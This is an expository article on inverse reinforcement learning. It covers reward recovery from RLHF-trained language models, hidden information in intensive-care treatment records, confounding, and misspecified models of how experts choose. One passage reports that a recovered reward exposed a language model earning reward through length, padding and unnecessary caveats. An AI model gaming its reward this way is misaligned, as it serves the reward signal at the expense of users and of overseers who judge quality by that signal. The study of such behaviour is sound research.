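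According to a comment in another program, for a simulated one-legged hopping robot, negative values of the first two inputs earn a bonus because "expert states are typically negative". The code actually penalizes them. It adds twice the lower of zero and the input, so an input of −1 earns −2. With the program's other terms, an input of −1 scores −2.5, an input of 1 scores −2, and zero scores best. Anyone who read only the comments would get the reward backwards, and being able to check this is an advantage of code over a network. But even if the code matched the comment, it would only describe how the expert's states differ from a learner's, without explaining why the expert moves that way. Rewards found by this method still trained the hopper to an average score of 2,143, close to the 2,212 it reached with the true reward.

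Sapora and colleagues acknowledge that the method can infer the wrong intent from the expert's demonstrations. In a task where the agent had to open two doors in a particular order, the programs often ignored the order. If the only examples are correct demonstrations and random ones, a program that just checks whether both doors are open may separate them perfectly. In a sorting task, some programs rewarded picking up and dropping both objects but ignored where the agent dropped them. The researchers suggest adding an example of the mistake, such as an agent that opens the doors in the wrong order, but someone has to suspect the mistake first.

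A readable program is easier than a network to turn into a hypothesis about the expert's reasons and easier to test, but it still has to be tested. For example, a program that rewards opening both doors implies that the expert would be happy to open them in either order. A researcher can test this by looking for a situation in which the opposite of the demonstrated order would be quicker.

### Language models with a known objective

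Nobody can compare the reward inferred from a human expert with the true one, but researchers can make this comparison with language models. Developers often train these models by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a separate network, the reward model, scores the replies. Researchers can train a language model on a known reward model, treat its replies as demonstrations, and check how much of the objective IRL recovers.

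*Insights from the Inverse* (Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues, 2024) recovered rewards from two small language models, of 70 million and 410 million parameters, trained to avoid toxic language. The recovered rewards classified test sentences as toxic or non-toxic with 84 and 89 per cent accuracy, slightly better than the true reward did. A perfect copy would only have equalled the true reward, so this accuracy mainly measures how well the recovered rewards detect toxicity, not how closely they match the training objective. The method also compared non-toxic replies from the trained model with toxic ones from the original model, pairs that someone who didn't know the objective couldn't have chosen. In a smaller experiment with 500 simple sentences, the rank correlation between the recovered and true rewards was only 0.40, where 1 would mean that both ranked the sentences in the same order.

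The recovered reward was still good enough for training. When the researchers retrained the smaller model with it, the rate of toxic replies fell from 12.4 to 6.2 per cent, compared with a fall to 6.7 per cent under the true reward.

Joselowitz and colleagues also found eight recovered rewards that classified about equally well, though some gave large penalties to toxic sentences and others gave large rewards to non-toxic ones. These differences must come from the fit, because all eight rewards came from the same training run on a model with a single known objective. That makes it hard to accept their view that the variety is a strength that reflects the variety of human preferences.

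Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Failures*, tried to reduce this ambiguity by concentrating on failures, which are pairs of replies that the recovered reward ranks wrongly or scores almost equally. They measured accuracy with F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms. They also measured the distance between the recovered and true rewards after removing differences of scale and starting point, so that 0 means a perfect match and 2 is the maximum:

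| Method | F1 | Distance from the true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Standard maximum entropy | 0.760 | 0.709 |
| Focus on failures, found with toxicity labels | 0.757 | 0.628 |
| Focus on failures, found from the reward's own scores | 0.802 | 0.822 |

In the table Patel and colleagues report, the best classifier is the furthest from the true reward, although they claim the opposite in the text. The closest match came from the version that used toxicity labels, which partly give away the answer. They also prove that stricter demands on the failures leave fewer rewards that fit. The smaller set isn't necessarily better, because the trained model sometimes gives a worse reply than the original, and requiring its reply to rank higher in every pair can exclude the true reward.

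The focus on failures did help with retraining. Models retrained on the resulting rewards gave toxic replies about 6 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for standard IRL and 4 per cent for the true reward.

The closest recovery of the three is in *IR³* by Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026). Their method looks at how training changed the model's replies. In theory, this kind of training multiplies the probability of each reply y to a prompt x by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, so

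reward(x, y) = β × log[ P_trained(y | x) / P_original(y | x) ] + a constant for each prompt

Here β is a setting that limits how far training moves the model from the original. If a reply's probability rises from 2 to 8 per cent, the first term is β × log 4, or about 1.39β. To estimate such rewards without computing the probabilities, the method takes one reply from the trained model and several from the original, and trains a network to pick out the trained model's reply.

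Beigi and colleagues tested this on a model with seven billion parameters and five known reward models. The recovered rewards had a rank correlation of 0.81 to 0.89 with the true ones and agreed with them on 84 to 88 per cent of comparisons between two replies. When they retrained the original model on the recovered rewards, a judge preferred its replies to those of the first trained model 46 to 49 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would mean no difference. So a reward that gets about one comparison in seven wrong can still train a model to give replies of nearly the same quality.

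They then looked for readable features inside the recovered reward. A second network split the reward model's internal activity into many features, and GPT-4o named the relevant ones after reading the texts that activated them most. For a model that had learned to earn reward with long answers, the names included repetition, padding and unnecessary caveats. The features came from the data and were named afterwards, which reverses the usual order. The names are still a language model's interpretation. The researchers also needed examples of the bad behaviour to find out which features mattered, so they had to know roughly what they were looking for.

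### From language models to drivers

These tests are much easier than inferring a human expert's reward. The trained models learned by maximising a single reward, and the third method assumes the same relation between reward and behaviour that the training aims for. The researchers could also collect as many replies as they liked to identical prompts. In the third study, the rank correlation fell from 0.89 with 50,000 pairs of replies to 0.79 with 5,000, and no driver will repeat the same merge even 5,000 times. The results therefore suggest that IRL can recover much of a reward when its assumptions hold, but they are poor evidence that it does so for people.

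A mismatch in these tests may mean that IRL inferred the model's reward incorrectly, or that the model learned something slightly different from its training objective. In the second case, even a perfect inference about the model would score below 1.

The third method also needs the model as it was before training, and it explains only what training changed. If the original model was already polite in every reply, the recovered reward can't show whether the training rewarded politeness. The nearest human equivalent would be to record the delivery driver before and after the employer starts docking pay for hard stops. Comparing the recordings could show how strongly the new rule affects the driver's braking, but not how much the driver already cared about a smooth ride.

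## Information the expert had and the record lacks

A network that learns its own features can still use only what the recordings contain, and experts often know more than that. A driver notices a pedestrian glancing at the road, and a doctor notices that a patient looks worse than an hour ago, but the data may not include either observation.

An unrecorded circumstance can change which action serves an aim, even when the aim is on the researcher's list. A doctor who wants every patient to recover may give different drugs to two patients whose records look identical, and no feature calculated from those records can explain why. This differs from leaving a feature out of the reward. If a driver minds only the risk from the car behind and the researcher left that risk out, the researcher can add it and fit the reward again, provided the camera filmed that car.

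### Two treatments and an unrecorded blood pressure

*Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example. Treatment A is best for the 25 per cent of patients who have low blood pressure, and treatment B is best for the rest. The doctors know each patient's blood pressure and always choose the better treatment. The dataset contains their choices but not the blood pressure.

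The patients all look alike to a researcher, and 75 per cent of them got B. Under the noisy-choice model, the reward for B must then exceed the reward for A by log(0.75/0.25), or about 1.10. The 25 per cent of decisions that were for A look like mistakes, although all of them were right.

Acting on this result would do harm. Suppose the right treatment cures 90 per cent of patients and the wrong one cures 50 per cent (these numbers are invented):

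| Rule for choosing the treatment | Patients cured |
|---|---|
| Doctors' own rule, based on blood pressure | 90% |
| B for everyone, as the inferred reward recommends | 80% |
| A for a random 25 per cent and B for the rest | 75% |

Some factors missing from a record could not have been reasons for the expert's choice. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) separates unrecorded factors that the expert can see from unrecorded noise that the expert can't see but that affects both the situation and the recorded action. Blood pressure, which the doctors saw, is the first kind. A gust of wind that shifts a car and jerks its steering wheel is noise, so the jerk isn't evidence of what the driver wanted.

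The expert can also know less than the record contains. If a database lists a blood test result under the time a nurse took the sample, but the doctor saw it two hours later, the doctor will seem to have ignored the result. Laidlaw and Russell point out that IRL and similar methods usually make strong assumptions about how much of the environment a person can observe.

### How much would have to be missing

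Benac and colleagues assume that the doctors chose well, and calculate how much information would have to be missing for that to be true. They give each episode n, such as one patient's stay in hospital, a set of hidden numbers zₙ. These stand for everything relevant that the record lacks. The objective is

minimise Σₙ ‖zₙ‖, subject to Σₙ,ₜ distance(aₙₜ, π\*(zₙ, xₙₜ)) ≤ ζ

Here xₙₜ is the recorded situation at step t, aₙₜ is the expert's action, π\* is the best policy for the inferred reward, and ζ is the most mismatch the researcher will tolerate. If every zₙ is zero, this is ordinary IRL. But zₙ could also encode the expert's whole list of actions and match them perfectly, so the method looks for the smallest zₙ that keeps the mismatch within ζ.

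The size of zₙ means nothing until something fixes its units. If the reward contained a weight multiplied by zₙ, someone could halve zₙ and double the weight without changing any prediction. Benac and colleagues avoid this by adding zₙ directly to the reward. They place a number of points among the recorded situations, and zₙ gives the extra reward for each action near each point in that episode:

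r(zₙ, x, a) = r_base(x, a) + Σₖ κ(x, μₖ) × zₙ,ₖ,ₐ

Here μₖ is the position of point k, and κ equals 1 at that point and falls towards 0 further away.

The fit has two phases:

1. Set every zₙ to zero and fit the base reward with the maximum causal entropy model. This explains as much of the behaviour as the recorded information can.
2. Freeze the base reward and find a zₙ for each episode that improves the match with the expert's actions. A penalty keeps zₙ small, and it applies once per episode, however many decisions zₙ helps to explain. Another penalty keeps the model's choices at zₙ = 0 close to those from phase 1, so any improvement has to come from zₙ.

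In both phases, another term ties action values to the reward, which discourages the model from just copying the expert.

In the blood-pressure example, phase 1 gives B an advantage of 1.10. Suppose phase 2 has to raise the probability of each actual choice to 95 per cent, which requires an advantage of log(0.95/0.05), or 2.94. The adjustment is then about 4.0 towards A for a patient who got A and about 1.8 towards B for a patient who got B, with an average of about 2.4 per patient.

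### Hiding information on purpose

Benac and colleagues tested the method by hiding information that they knew the expert had used. In the simplest task, a simulated agent moved up to a central square and then went left or right, depending on a setting that only the expert could see. Two longer tasks added another choice between left and right. In one, a single hidden setting controlled both choices, and in the other, each choice had its own hidden setting.

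They also used a simulator in which the expert decides each month, for 30 months, whether to give a cancer patient chemotherapy. Finally, they used records of 1,684 intensive-care stays by patients with dangerously low blood pressure. Every hour, the doctors could give a vasopressor (a drug that raises blood pressure), fluid, both or neither.

| Task | Information available to the method | Actions matched by ordinary IRL | Actions matched with zₙ | Average size of zₙ |
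|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, one choice | Position | 67.9% | 99.6% | 1.2 |
| Navigation, two choices, one setting | Position | 59.6% | 98.4% | 1.1 |
| Navigation, two choices, two settings | Position | 59.4% | 97.1% | 2.7 |
| Cancer simulator | All but one tissue measurement | 93.7% | 97.7% | 0.54 |
| Cancer simulator | Time and two tissue measurements | 91.7% | 97.2% | 0.91 |
| Cancer simulator | Time only | 87.9% | 96.3% | 1.65 |
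| Intensive care | All recorded features | 63.2% | 89.4% | 5.63 |
| Intensive care | Time and weak predictors | 55.2% | 90.7% | 13.56 |
| Intensive care | Time only | 54.8% | 90.2% | 13.66 |

The navigation figures cover only the places where the hidden setting matters. Elsewhere, ordinary IRL was right more than 99 per cent of the time.

The size of zₙ closely tracked the amount of hidden information. It was about the same whether one hidden setting controlled one choice or two, and more than twice as large with two hidden settings. In the cancer simulator, zₙ grew as the researchers hid more, and the largest adjustments fell near the months when ordinary IRL made most of its errors. In intensive care, adding features that barely predict treatment hardly changed zₙ, but adding all the recorded features cut it by more than half.

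The 5.63 that remains after that cut is harder to interpret. Benac and colleagues suggest that the doctors used bedside assessments and other details that the database lacks, which is very plausible. But disagreements and mistakes among the doctors would also increase zₙ. The simulated experts all knew the hidden facts and acted on them, so these tests don't show how the method handles experts who make mistakes. The match of about 90 per cent doesn't help decide between these explanations, because the method fits each patient's zₙ to that patient's own treatments. The match therefore measures how well zₙ can describe past decisions rather than predict new ones.

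### Treating the same departures as mistakes

Bovenzi, Carmel and colleagues made the opposite assumption about patients from the same intensive-care database in *Pruning the Path to Optimal Care* (2024). They studied 4,488 patients with low blood pressure and 6,224 with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and tried to remove poor decisions before inferring the doctors' priorities. Leo Benac and Finale Doshi-Velez worked on both studies.

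They first sorted the patients' measurements into 200 states and fitted a reward to each state with maximum entropy IRL. Then they compared the expected reward of every treatment given with that of the best treatment available, and scored each patient's care as

C = exp(−average shortfall in reward)

A score of 1 means the doctors always made the best choice according to the fitted reward. In the main analysis, the researchers discarded the half of patients with the lowest scores and refitted the reward to the rest.

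In the blood-pressure example, this procedure would discard every patient who got A, along with a third of those who got B. Only patients who got B would remain, so the new fit would favor B even more strongly. The data would look cleaner because the researcher had deleted every case that showed when A is the right treatment.

Pruning changed some of the treatments recommended for the real patients. Bovenzi and colleagues take this as a sign of greater accuracy, but the change doesn't show that the new recommendations are better. The patients with the lowest scores also tended to finish in worse states, but the inferred reward determines both the scores and which states count as worse.

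Deaths in hospital provide a check from outside the model, and they were not significantly related to which patients the method discarded (p = 0.29 for low blood pressure and 0.51 for sepsis). We would expect this if the unusual treatments suited the patients who got them. It could also happen if the doctors made most of their mistakes with healthier patients, or if the mistakes harmed patients without killing them. Bovenzi and colleagues rightly call death a limited measure.

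They also report that, among patients with low blood pressure, Black patients would benefit more than White patients from the consensus treatment. "Benefit" here means a higher inferred reward, so the finding is that Black patients' treatment departed further from the consensus. White patients make up 86 per cent of this group, so the consensus mostly reflects their care. The difference could reflect worse care for Black patients, consistent with other research on racial disparities, or differences in their condition that the database doesn't record.

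### Why the recordings can't settle the question

For each recorded situation x, the data contain only the share of decisions that went to each action, P(a | x). Rewards equal to the logarithms of the shares always fit them as noisy choices, with no hidden information. But a researcher can also always explain them without any mistakes:

P(a | x) = Σᵤ P(u | x) × [1 if a is the best action given x and u, otherwise 0]

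Here u could be any unrecorded fact that makes A best for 25 per cent of patients and B best for the others. If the doctors had given A to a random quarter of their patients, the data and the average adjustment of 2.4 would be the same. Data from more patients would only give more precise estimates of the shares given A and B.

Repeated decisions about the same patient provide a little more evidence. If some patients always get A and others always get B, one lasting fact about each patient could explain the pattern with a small zₙ, whereas explaining it by slips that come and go would require a larger zₙ. But a lasting mistake, such as a wrong diagnosis on the first day, produces the same pattern.

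Another possibility is that the doctors have different aims. If a quarter of them preferred A, the overall shares would again be 25 and 75 per cent. A record of which doctor treated each patient would help, because if each doctor gave A to about a quarter of patients, a fixed preference for one treatment couldn't explain the pattern.

In *Inverse Decision Modeling*, Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar (2021) argue that nobody can infer anything useful from behaviour without assuming something about how the person decides. Benac and colleagues are open about their own assumption, writing that someone who trusts the data collection may prefer to see mistakes by the doctors, while someone who trusts the doctors may prefer to see information missing from the record.

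### Finding out what the doctors knew

The most direct remedy is to get the missing measurement. Suppose a researcher reads the handwritten notes on 20 patients, five of whom got treatment A, and finds that those five were the only ones with low blood pressure. If the choice of treatment had nothing to do with blood pressure, the chance of this would be 1 in 15,504. If the notes don't mention blood pressure, the hospital can start recording it.

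Interviews are quicker and can suggest what to look for. But a doctor who explains a decision weeks later may give a reason that played no part in it, so the researcher should check the reason against measurements.

Both IRL methods can help choose which charts to read. The adjustments in zₙ point to the patients and times that the records explain worst, and the lowest scores in Bovenzi and colleagues' method give a similar list. Reading those patients' charts would be a better use of the list than deleting the patients from the data.

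A match between treatment and blood pressure would show that the doctors responded to blood pressure, but not that they were right to. To show that they were right, the researcher needs to know how similar patients fare under each treatment, ideally from a trial that assigns treatments at random. Rambachan (2022), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, describes the same obstacle in studies of doctors, judges and managers, where researchers know neither what these people prefer nor what information they have. He sets out assumptions under which researchers can still identify systematic mistakes.

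In one well-studied case, outside evidence suggests that the experts made errors. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2022) found in *Diagnosing Physician Error* that doctors test too many patients for heart attacks and also miss patients they should test. They confirmed this by comparing shifts when doctors tested more with shifts when they tested less. Financial incentives can't easily explain errors in both directions. A doctor might still have had an unrecorded reason not to test a high-risk patient, such as the patient being too frail to benefit from treatment.

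Slides by Obermeyer (2023) describe a way to rule out private information as the reason doctors left some patients untested. Doctors order two cheap tests, an ECG and a blood test for troponin, even for patients who have a very low risk or would gain little from treatment. If a patient didn't get even one of these, the doctor probably never suspected a heart attack. Among the untested patients, 19 per cent had no ECG, and 4.9 per cent of those soon had an adverse event. Of the 41 per cent with no troponin test, 6.6 per cent did. These doctors were unlikely to be acting on better information than the researchers had. The argument works only because the records contain another action that shows what the doctor suspected.

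### A tail light that the drone can't see

Missing information can ruin the result even when the researcher already knows what the expert wants. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a drone that films one car following another on a motorway. The driver behind watches the tail light of the car in front and accelerates only if that car isn't slowing down. The drone footage doesn't show the tail light. The driver earns a reward of α for keeping a good distance and 0 otherwise:

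| Car in front | Driver behind | Reward | Appears in the recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slows | Doesn't accelerate | α | Yes |
| Doesn't slow | Accelerates | α | Yes |
| Slows | Accelerates | 0 | No |
| Doesn't slow | Doesn't accelerate | 0 | No |

In the recordings, both actions always lead to a good distance, so the choice between them seems not to matter. IRL therefore accepts any policy, including one that always accelerates. The car in front slows half the time, so that policy earns only 0.5α on average, while the driver earns α. Choosing actions at random, in the same proportions as the driver, also earns 0.5α.

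The slowing of the car in front is an unobserved confounder, a hidden factor that affects both the action and its outcome. The recordings show what happens when a driver chooses to accelerate, which this driver does only when it is safe. A planner needs to know what would happen if the car accelerated regardless:

P(good distance | driver accelerates) = 1

P(good distance | do(accelerate)) = 0.5

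The "do" marks an action that someone imposes from outside, regardless of what the car in front is doing. In this example, the researcher knows that the driver wants to keep a good distance, and the only error is in the predicted effects of the actions. The hospital records have the same flaw. With the invented cure rates, 90 per cent of patients on each treatment recover, so the treatments look interchangeable.

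Other recorded variables can sometimes make up for the missing one. Bareinboim and colleagues give exact conditions for when this works. Roughly, the recorded variables must account for every connection between the expert's action and the outcome apart from the effect of the action itself. Using every recorded variable can give worse results than using a well-chosen subset. In simulations of one set of causal relationships, imitators that used all the recorded variables missed the expert's performance by an average of 0.13 per cent, compared with 0.04 per cent for those that used only the variables chosen by the researchers' criterion. To apply the criterion, a researcher has to identify the hidden factors, such as the tail light, and include them in a diagram of what affects what.

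### Reading trade-offs from patient histories

Some information that seems to be missing is in the record, but under an earlier date. A growing tumour and a shrinking one may be the same size today, and a doctor may treat them differently. Bica, Hüyük and colleagues (2020), in *Learning "What-If" Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making*, therefore base the reward on the patient's whole history h:

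R(h, a) = w₁ × E[tumour volume after a | h] + w₂ × E[side effects after a | h]

The two expectations are predictions of what would happen to this patient under treatment a, even if the doctor didn't give that treatment. Both weights should be negative. If w₁ has the larger magnitude, Bica and colleagues describe the doctor as treating more aggressively.

Ordinary predictions of a treatment's effects from hospital data are often wrong. Doctors tend to treat patients whose tumours have been growing, and if those patients are also more prone to side effects, the treatment will look more harmful than it is. Bica and colleagues' method, counterfactual IRL, uses a prediction model designed to remove this bias, then infers the weights with the simpler version of Abbeel and Ng's algorithm. That algorithm doesn't guarantee that its weights match the expert's, so they need testing.

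Bica and colleagues tested counterfactual IRL on simulated patients whose condition depended on their last five treatments. An artificial doctor with weights of −0.3 on tumour volume and −0.7 on side effects treated 10,000 of them. Over ten runs, counterfactual IRL came closest to those weights. A version that used the histories but didn't correct the bias also found the right trade-off, though its weights varied much more from run to run. A version that used only the current measurements failed to recover the weights, and it matched 62.5 per cent of the doctor's treatments, compared with 81.8 per cent for counterfactual IRL. This version misrepresented the doctor's priorities because it ignored the history, even though the data contained all the relevant facts.

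The label "aggressive" depends on the units. Bica and colleagues scaled tumour volume by a maximum of 50 and side effects by a maximum of 15. By their definition, a doctor with weights of −0.7 on tumour volume and −0.3 on side effects is aggressive. Yet if both scales start at zero, this doctor would accept 1.4 more units of tumour volume to avoid one unit of side effects, measured in the original units.

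Bica and colleagues then applied the method to 6,631 intensive-care patients who had received antibiotics. Temperature got the largest weight, followed by white blood cell count, and the resulting policy matched 83.4 per cent of the doctors' decisions. They find these weights consistent with clinical practice, because fever and a high white cell count are warning signs of serious infection. But the weights apply to the predicted results of treatment, not to warning signs. A doctor can use fever to decide who needs antibiotics while caring about the infection rather than the temperature.

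The what-if predictions also require that the records contain everything that affected both the treatment and its outcome. Bica and colleagues state this assumption, which is standard in such work but doubtful in intensive care. If a doctor prescribes antibiotics for an infected wound that is missing from the database, and the wound also causes a fever, the fit may attribute the decision to the fever. In the blood-pressure example, the method would predict a 90 per cent chance of recovery under either treatment. Those doctors cared only about recovery, but any weight on it would fit their decisions equally well, because the predicted chance of recovery would be the same whichever treatment they chose.

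## Assumptions about how the expert chooses

Even with a complete record and the right features, the researcher has to assume how the expert gets from a reward to an action in order to infer the reward. This includes how far ahead the expert looks, what they expect to happen and how often they make mistakes. These assumptions make up the behavioural model, and an error in them changes the inferred reward.

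### Ten now or twelve later

Suppose an expert with a discount factor of 0.8 can have 10 now or 12 one step later. The later prize is worth 12 × 0.8 = 9.6 to them now, so they take the 10. An observer who doesn't know the size of the later prize and assumes a discount factor of 0.95 concludes that it must be less than 10/0.95, or about 10.53, which rules out the true value of 12.

A driver might choose between holding speed, which saves time worth 10 to them now, and slowing early, which avoids a hard stop one step later and is worth 12 to them. If the driver is impatient enough to hold speed, an observer who assumes too much patience will conclude that the driver doesn't much mind hard stops.

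The model of noisy choice gives an estimate instead of a limit. With a sharpness of 1, this driver holds speed about 60 per cent of the time, which implies that holding speed is worth 0.4 more than slowing. The estimate then depends on the assumed discount factor:

| Assumed discount factor | Inferred value of avoiding the hard stop |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | 13.7 |
| 0.8 | 12.0 |
| 0.9 | 10.7 |
| 0.95 | 10.1 |

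Every row fits the recordings perfectly, because the recordings determine only the product of the two numbers, 9.6. The error in the inferred value grows with the delay. For a benefit ten steps away, an observer who assumed 0.95 would estimate its value to this driver at only 18 per cent of the true figure.

Impatience is only one possible explanation. A driver with a discount factor of 0.95 would also prefer to hold speed if they thought slowing had less than an 88 per cent chance of preventing the hard stop.

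Recordings with different delays can help to identify the discount factor. If the driver holds speed 91 per cent of the time when the hard stop is two steps away, avoiding it is worth about 7.68 now. Dividing 7.68 by 9.6 gives a discount factor of 0.8. This calculation assumes that value falls by the same proportion at every step. Skalse and Abate cite extensive research suggesting that people instead discount hyperbolically, with value falling quickly at first and then more slowly. If the value after t steps were 12/(1 + 0.25t), it would be 9.6 after one step and 8 after two. The same calculation would then give a discount factor of 0.83 and an undiscounted value of 11.5 rather than 12. The error is small because the assumed model is nearly right over two steps.

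### Any reward fits with some way of choosing

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked what a researcher can infer without assuming anything about how the expert chooses. They use "planner" to mean the rule that turns a reward into a policy, including all of the expert's foresight, biases and mistakes. A planner and a reward are a fitting pair if together they produce the observed policy.

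For any policy and any reward, some planner makes the pair fit. At the extreme, the planner ignores the reward and always returns the observed policy. The driver who holds speed therefore fits all of these descriptions:

| What the driver wants | How the driver chooses |
|---|---|
| To save time and avoid hard stops | Plans ahead, but impatiently |
| To do exactly what they do (a reward of 1 for each action they take, 0 for any other) | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward |
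| Not to do what they do (a reward of −1 for each action they take, 0 for any other) | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward |
| Nothing (every reward is 0) | Follows a fixed rule for each situation |

The third driver always picks the option they like least. This is different from minimising penalties, which is another way of maximising a reward.

Watching the driver on more roads doesn't exclude any of these descriptions, because each can reproduce the driver's behaviour on every road. Ambiguity about the reward is less severe when the behavioural model is known, because new environments can reduce it. Armstrong and Mindermann also apply an earlier theorem to a robot that tries to serve the person. They show that whatever the robot does, its loss is at least half of the worst possible loss under some reward that fits the person's behaviour.

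### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

The natural reply is that the strange descriptions are contrived and a researcher should prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Their argument against this reply has three steps:

1. Any pair that fits can produce the policy, by running the planner on the reward. A program for the policy therefore needs to be only slightly longer than a program for the simplest pair.
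2. A few more lines turn the policy into any of the last three descriptions in the table. For example, the program can give a reward of 1 to whatever the policy does and add the instruction to pick the highest reward.
3. So these descriptions are, at most, slightly longer than the simplest pair that fits.

The true pair of reward and planner also has an opposite with a description of nearly the same length, because reversing the sign of the reward and making the planner reverse it back takes only a few symbols.

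They also argue that a sensible description of a person is much longer than the strange ones, because it must specify how strong each bias is in each situation. In one experiment they cite, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible description would also have to define what counts as a mistake, although cultures disagree about this and individuals change their minds.

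The argument assumes that "slightly longer" is close enough to a tie, but small differences in length can matter. Under the usual simplicity prior, each extra bit halves a description's probability, so if the opposite pair needed ten more bits, the prior would favour the true pair by 1,024 to 1. The proof allows such a gap, but it doesn't show that the true pair is the shorter one. A weaker objection is that program length depends on the programming language, and the proof assumes a language in which the extra steps are short. Someone could design a language that writes the sensible pair as a single symbol, but they would first need to know which pair that is.

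Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that sensible descriptions are much longer, but they support this only with informal arguments. Their main conclusion doesn't depend on it, because even if a sensible pair were among the shortest, the strange pairs would be too.

The argument also affects predictions less than labels. The shortest program for a careful driver's policy may well contain a list of penalties and a procedure for planning with them. The last description in the table would then contain that list too, as part of how the driver chooses. Choosing the simplest program could reveal this structure without settling which part of it to call the driver's reward.

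Other definitions of simplicity don't solve the problem. Armstrong and Mindermann show that counting a program's running time as well as its length still ranks strange pairs of planner and reward among the simplest. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude the three pairs in the table, but it would allow mixtures, such as a driver who wants nothing in half of all situations and wants exactly what they do in the other half.

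### Assumptions that narrow the choice

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a researcher needs "normative assumptions" about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational. They argue that people must share some of these assumptions, because people often agree about what others want and when others are being irrational.

The fairly modest assumption that the driver does better than chance by their own standards rules out the explanations that they pick what they like least or that they want nothing. It doesn't rule out the explanation that they want to do exactly what they do, because by that standard they succeed perfectly. Ruling that out takes a different assumption, for example that the reward depends only on a few features such as jerk and delay.

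When researchers combine noisy choice with a short feature list, as in ordinary IRL, they make assumptions about both how the expert errs and what the expert wants. A bad fit can show that at least one of these assumptions is wrong, but a good fit can't show that the researchers have correctly separated the expert's wants from the expert's mistakes.

Evidence about how someone decides can also help identify what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who is playing poker against Bob with a hand that only one unlikely pair of cards can beat. Bob has been betting confidently, and Alice calls. She may want the money and believe, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and believe, based on his confidence, that he holds the unlikely pair. These two rewards are exact opposites, and knowing whether she relied on the cards or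 on Bob's confidence would distinguish them. But a researcher would first have to work out which processes in her brain represent the cards and which represent Bob.

### How wrong the behavioural model can be

In practice, researchers assume a behavioural model, and it is never exactly right. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which errors in this model are harmless by two standards, when data are unlimited and the reward can take any form. The weaker standard requires the inferred reward to have the same best policies as the true one, and the stronger requires it to rank all policies in the same order.

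A model that assumes the expert is perfect tolerates no error by either standard. Ramachandran and Amir's model of noisy choice gets the best policies right for any expert who takes every action at least occasionally and the best ones most often, whatever the exact form of the noise. By the stronger standard, it tolerates only a wrong value for the sharpness, and the maximum causal entropy model tolerates only a wrong value for its noise setting.

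None of these models is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong beliefs about the effects of actions. Skalse and Abate noted that their standards required an exact match, and that nearly correct values would presumably give similar rankings. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) then replaced the yes-or-no standards with a distance between rewards. A distance of 0 means two rewards rank all policies identically, and 1 means they rank them in opposite orders. Unrelated rewards are about 0.5 apart.

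They proved that if the assumed discount factor is wrong at all, no guarantee better than 0.5 is possible, provided that actions make some difference to what happens next. The slow-lane example shows why. Arriving earns 10, every other step earns 0, and a driver with a discount factor of 0.90 uses the two lanes equally often. An observer assumes 0.91. One reward that fits gives 182 for entering the slow lane and −190 for going on from it to the destination:

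| Discount factor | Total for the slow lane | Total for the fast lane |
|---|---|---|
| 0.91 (assumed) | 182 − 172.9 = 9.1 | 9.1 |
| 0.90 (the driver's own) | 182 − 171 = 11 | 9 |

The reward makes the two lanes equally good under the assumed discount factor, which fits the recordings, but it clearly favours the slow lane under the driver's actual discount factor. Larger bonuses and penalties would make this error arbitrarily large, and reversing them would make the reward favour the fast lane instead. The problem remains even if the two discount factors are closer together, because still larger bonuses and penalties would produce the same error.

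A similar theorem applies when the observer is wrong about the dynamics. In one of Skalse and Abate's examples, an agent moves on a slippery grid, where a step to the right is equally likely to go straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right. Suppose one reward gives 1 for each of these moves, and another gives −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each diagonal, which also averages 1. With matching rewards for the other directions, the two lead to the same behaviour on the slippery grid. If the observer thinks the grid isn't slippery, only the rewards for straight moves count, and the two would lead the agent in opposite directions.

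To infer an expert's reward correctly, an observer needs to model the dynamics as the expert believes them to be. A driver who thinks their brakes are weaker than they are will slow down early, and an observer who assumes the driver knows the true braking distance may conclude that the driver is unusually afraid of being close to other cars.

Skalse and Abate also proved that an arbitrarily small change in behaviour can reverse the inferred ranking. This matters little when the preference is weak. If a driver uses the slow lane 50.1 per cent of the time, a tiny error could turn this into 49.9 per cent and reverse the inferred preference. Their measure of distance between rewards ignores the size of the rewards, so it counts this as the largest possible error, even though the numbers make it clear that the driver hardly cares which lane to use.

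All three results concern the worst case, where a single pair of rewards is enough to rule out a guarantee. Skalse and Abate point out that restricting the possible rewards might avoid some of the failures, as long as the restricted set still contains the true reward.

### Conditions that keep small errors small

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reached a more hopeful conclusion. They measure the error in the behavioural model by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 when the model predicts the expert's choices with the right probabilities and grows as the predictions get worse. Under their conditions,

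average of ‖inferred parameters − true parameters‖² ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence

The parameters are the numbers that define the reward, such as its weights. The average on the left is over possible sets of recordings, and the one on the right is over the situations the expert visits. The constant c measures how sharply the probability of the expert's choices falls as the parameters move away from their best values.

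The example of the driver who holds speed roughly fits this formula. If the observer assumes a discount factor of 0.95, the model's predictions at the true reward have a KL divergence of 0.39 from the driver's choices, and the inferred value is 1.9 too low. If the observer assumes 0.81, the divergence is 0.0017 and the inferred value is only 0.15 too low. The squared errors are 3.6 and 0.022, roughly ten times the divergence in both cases.

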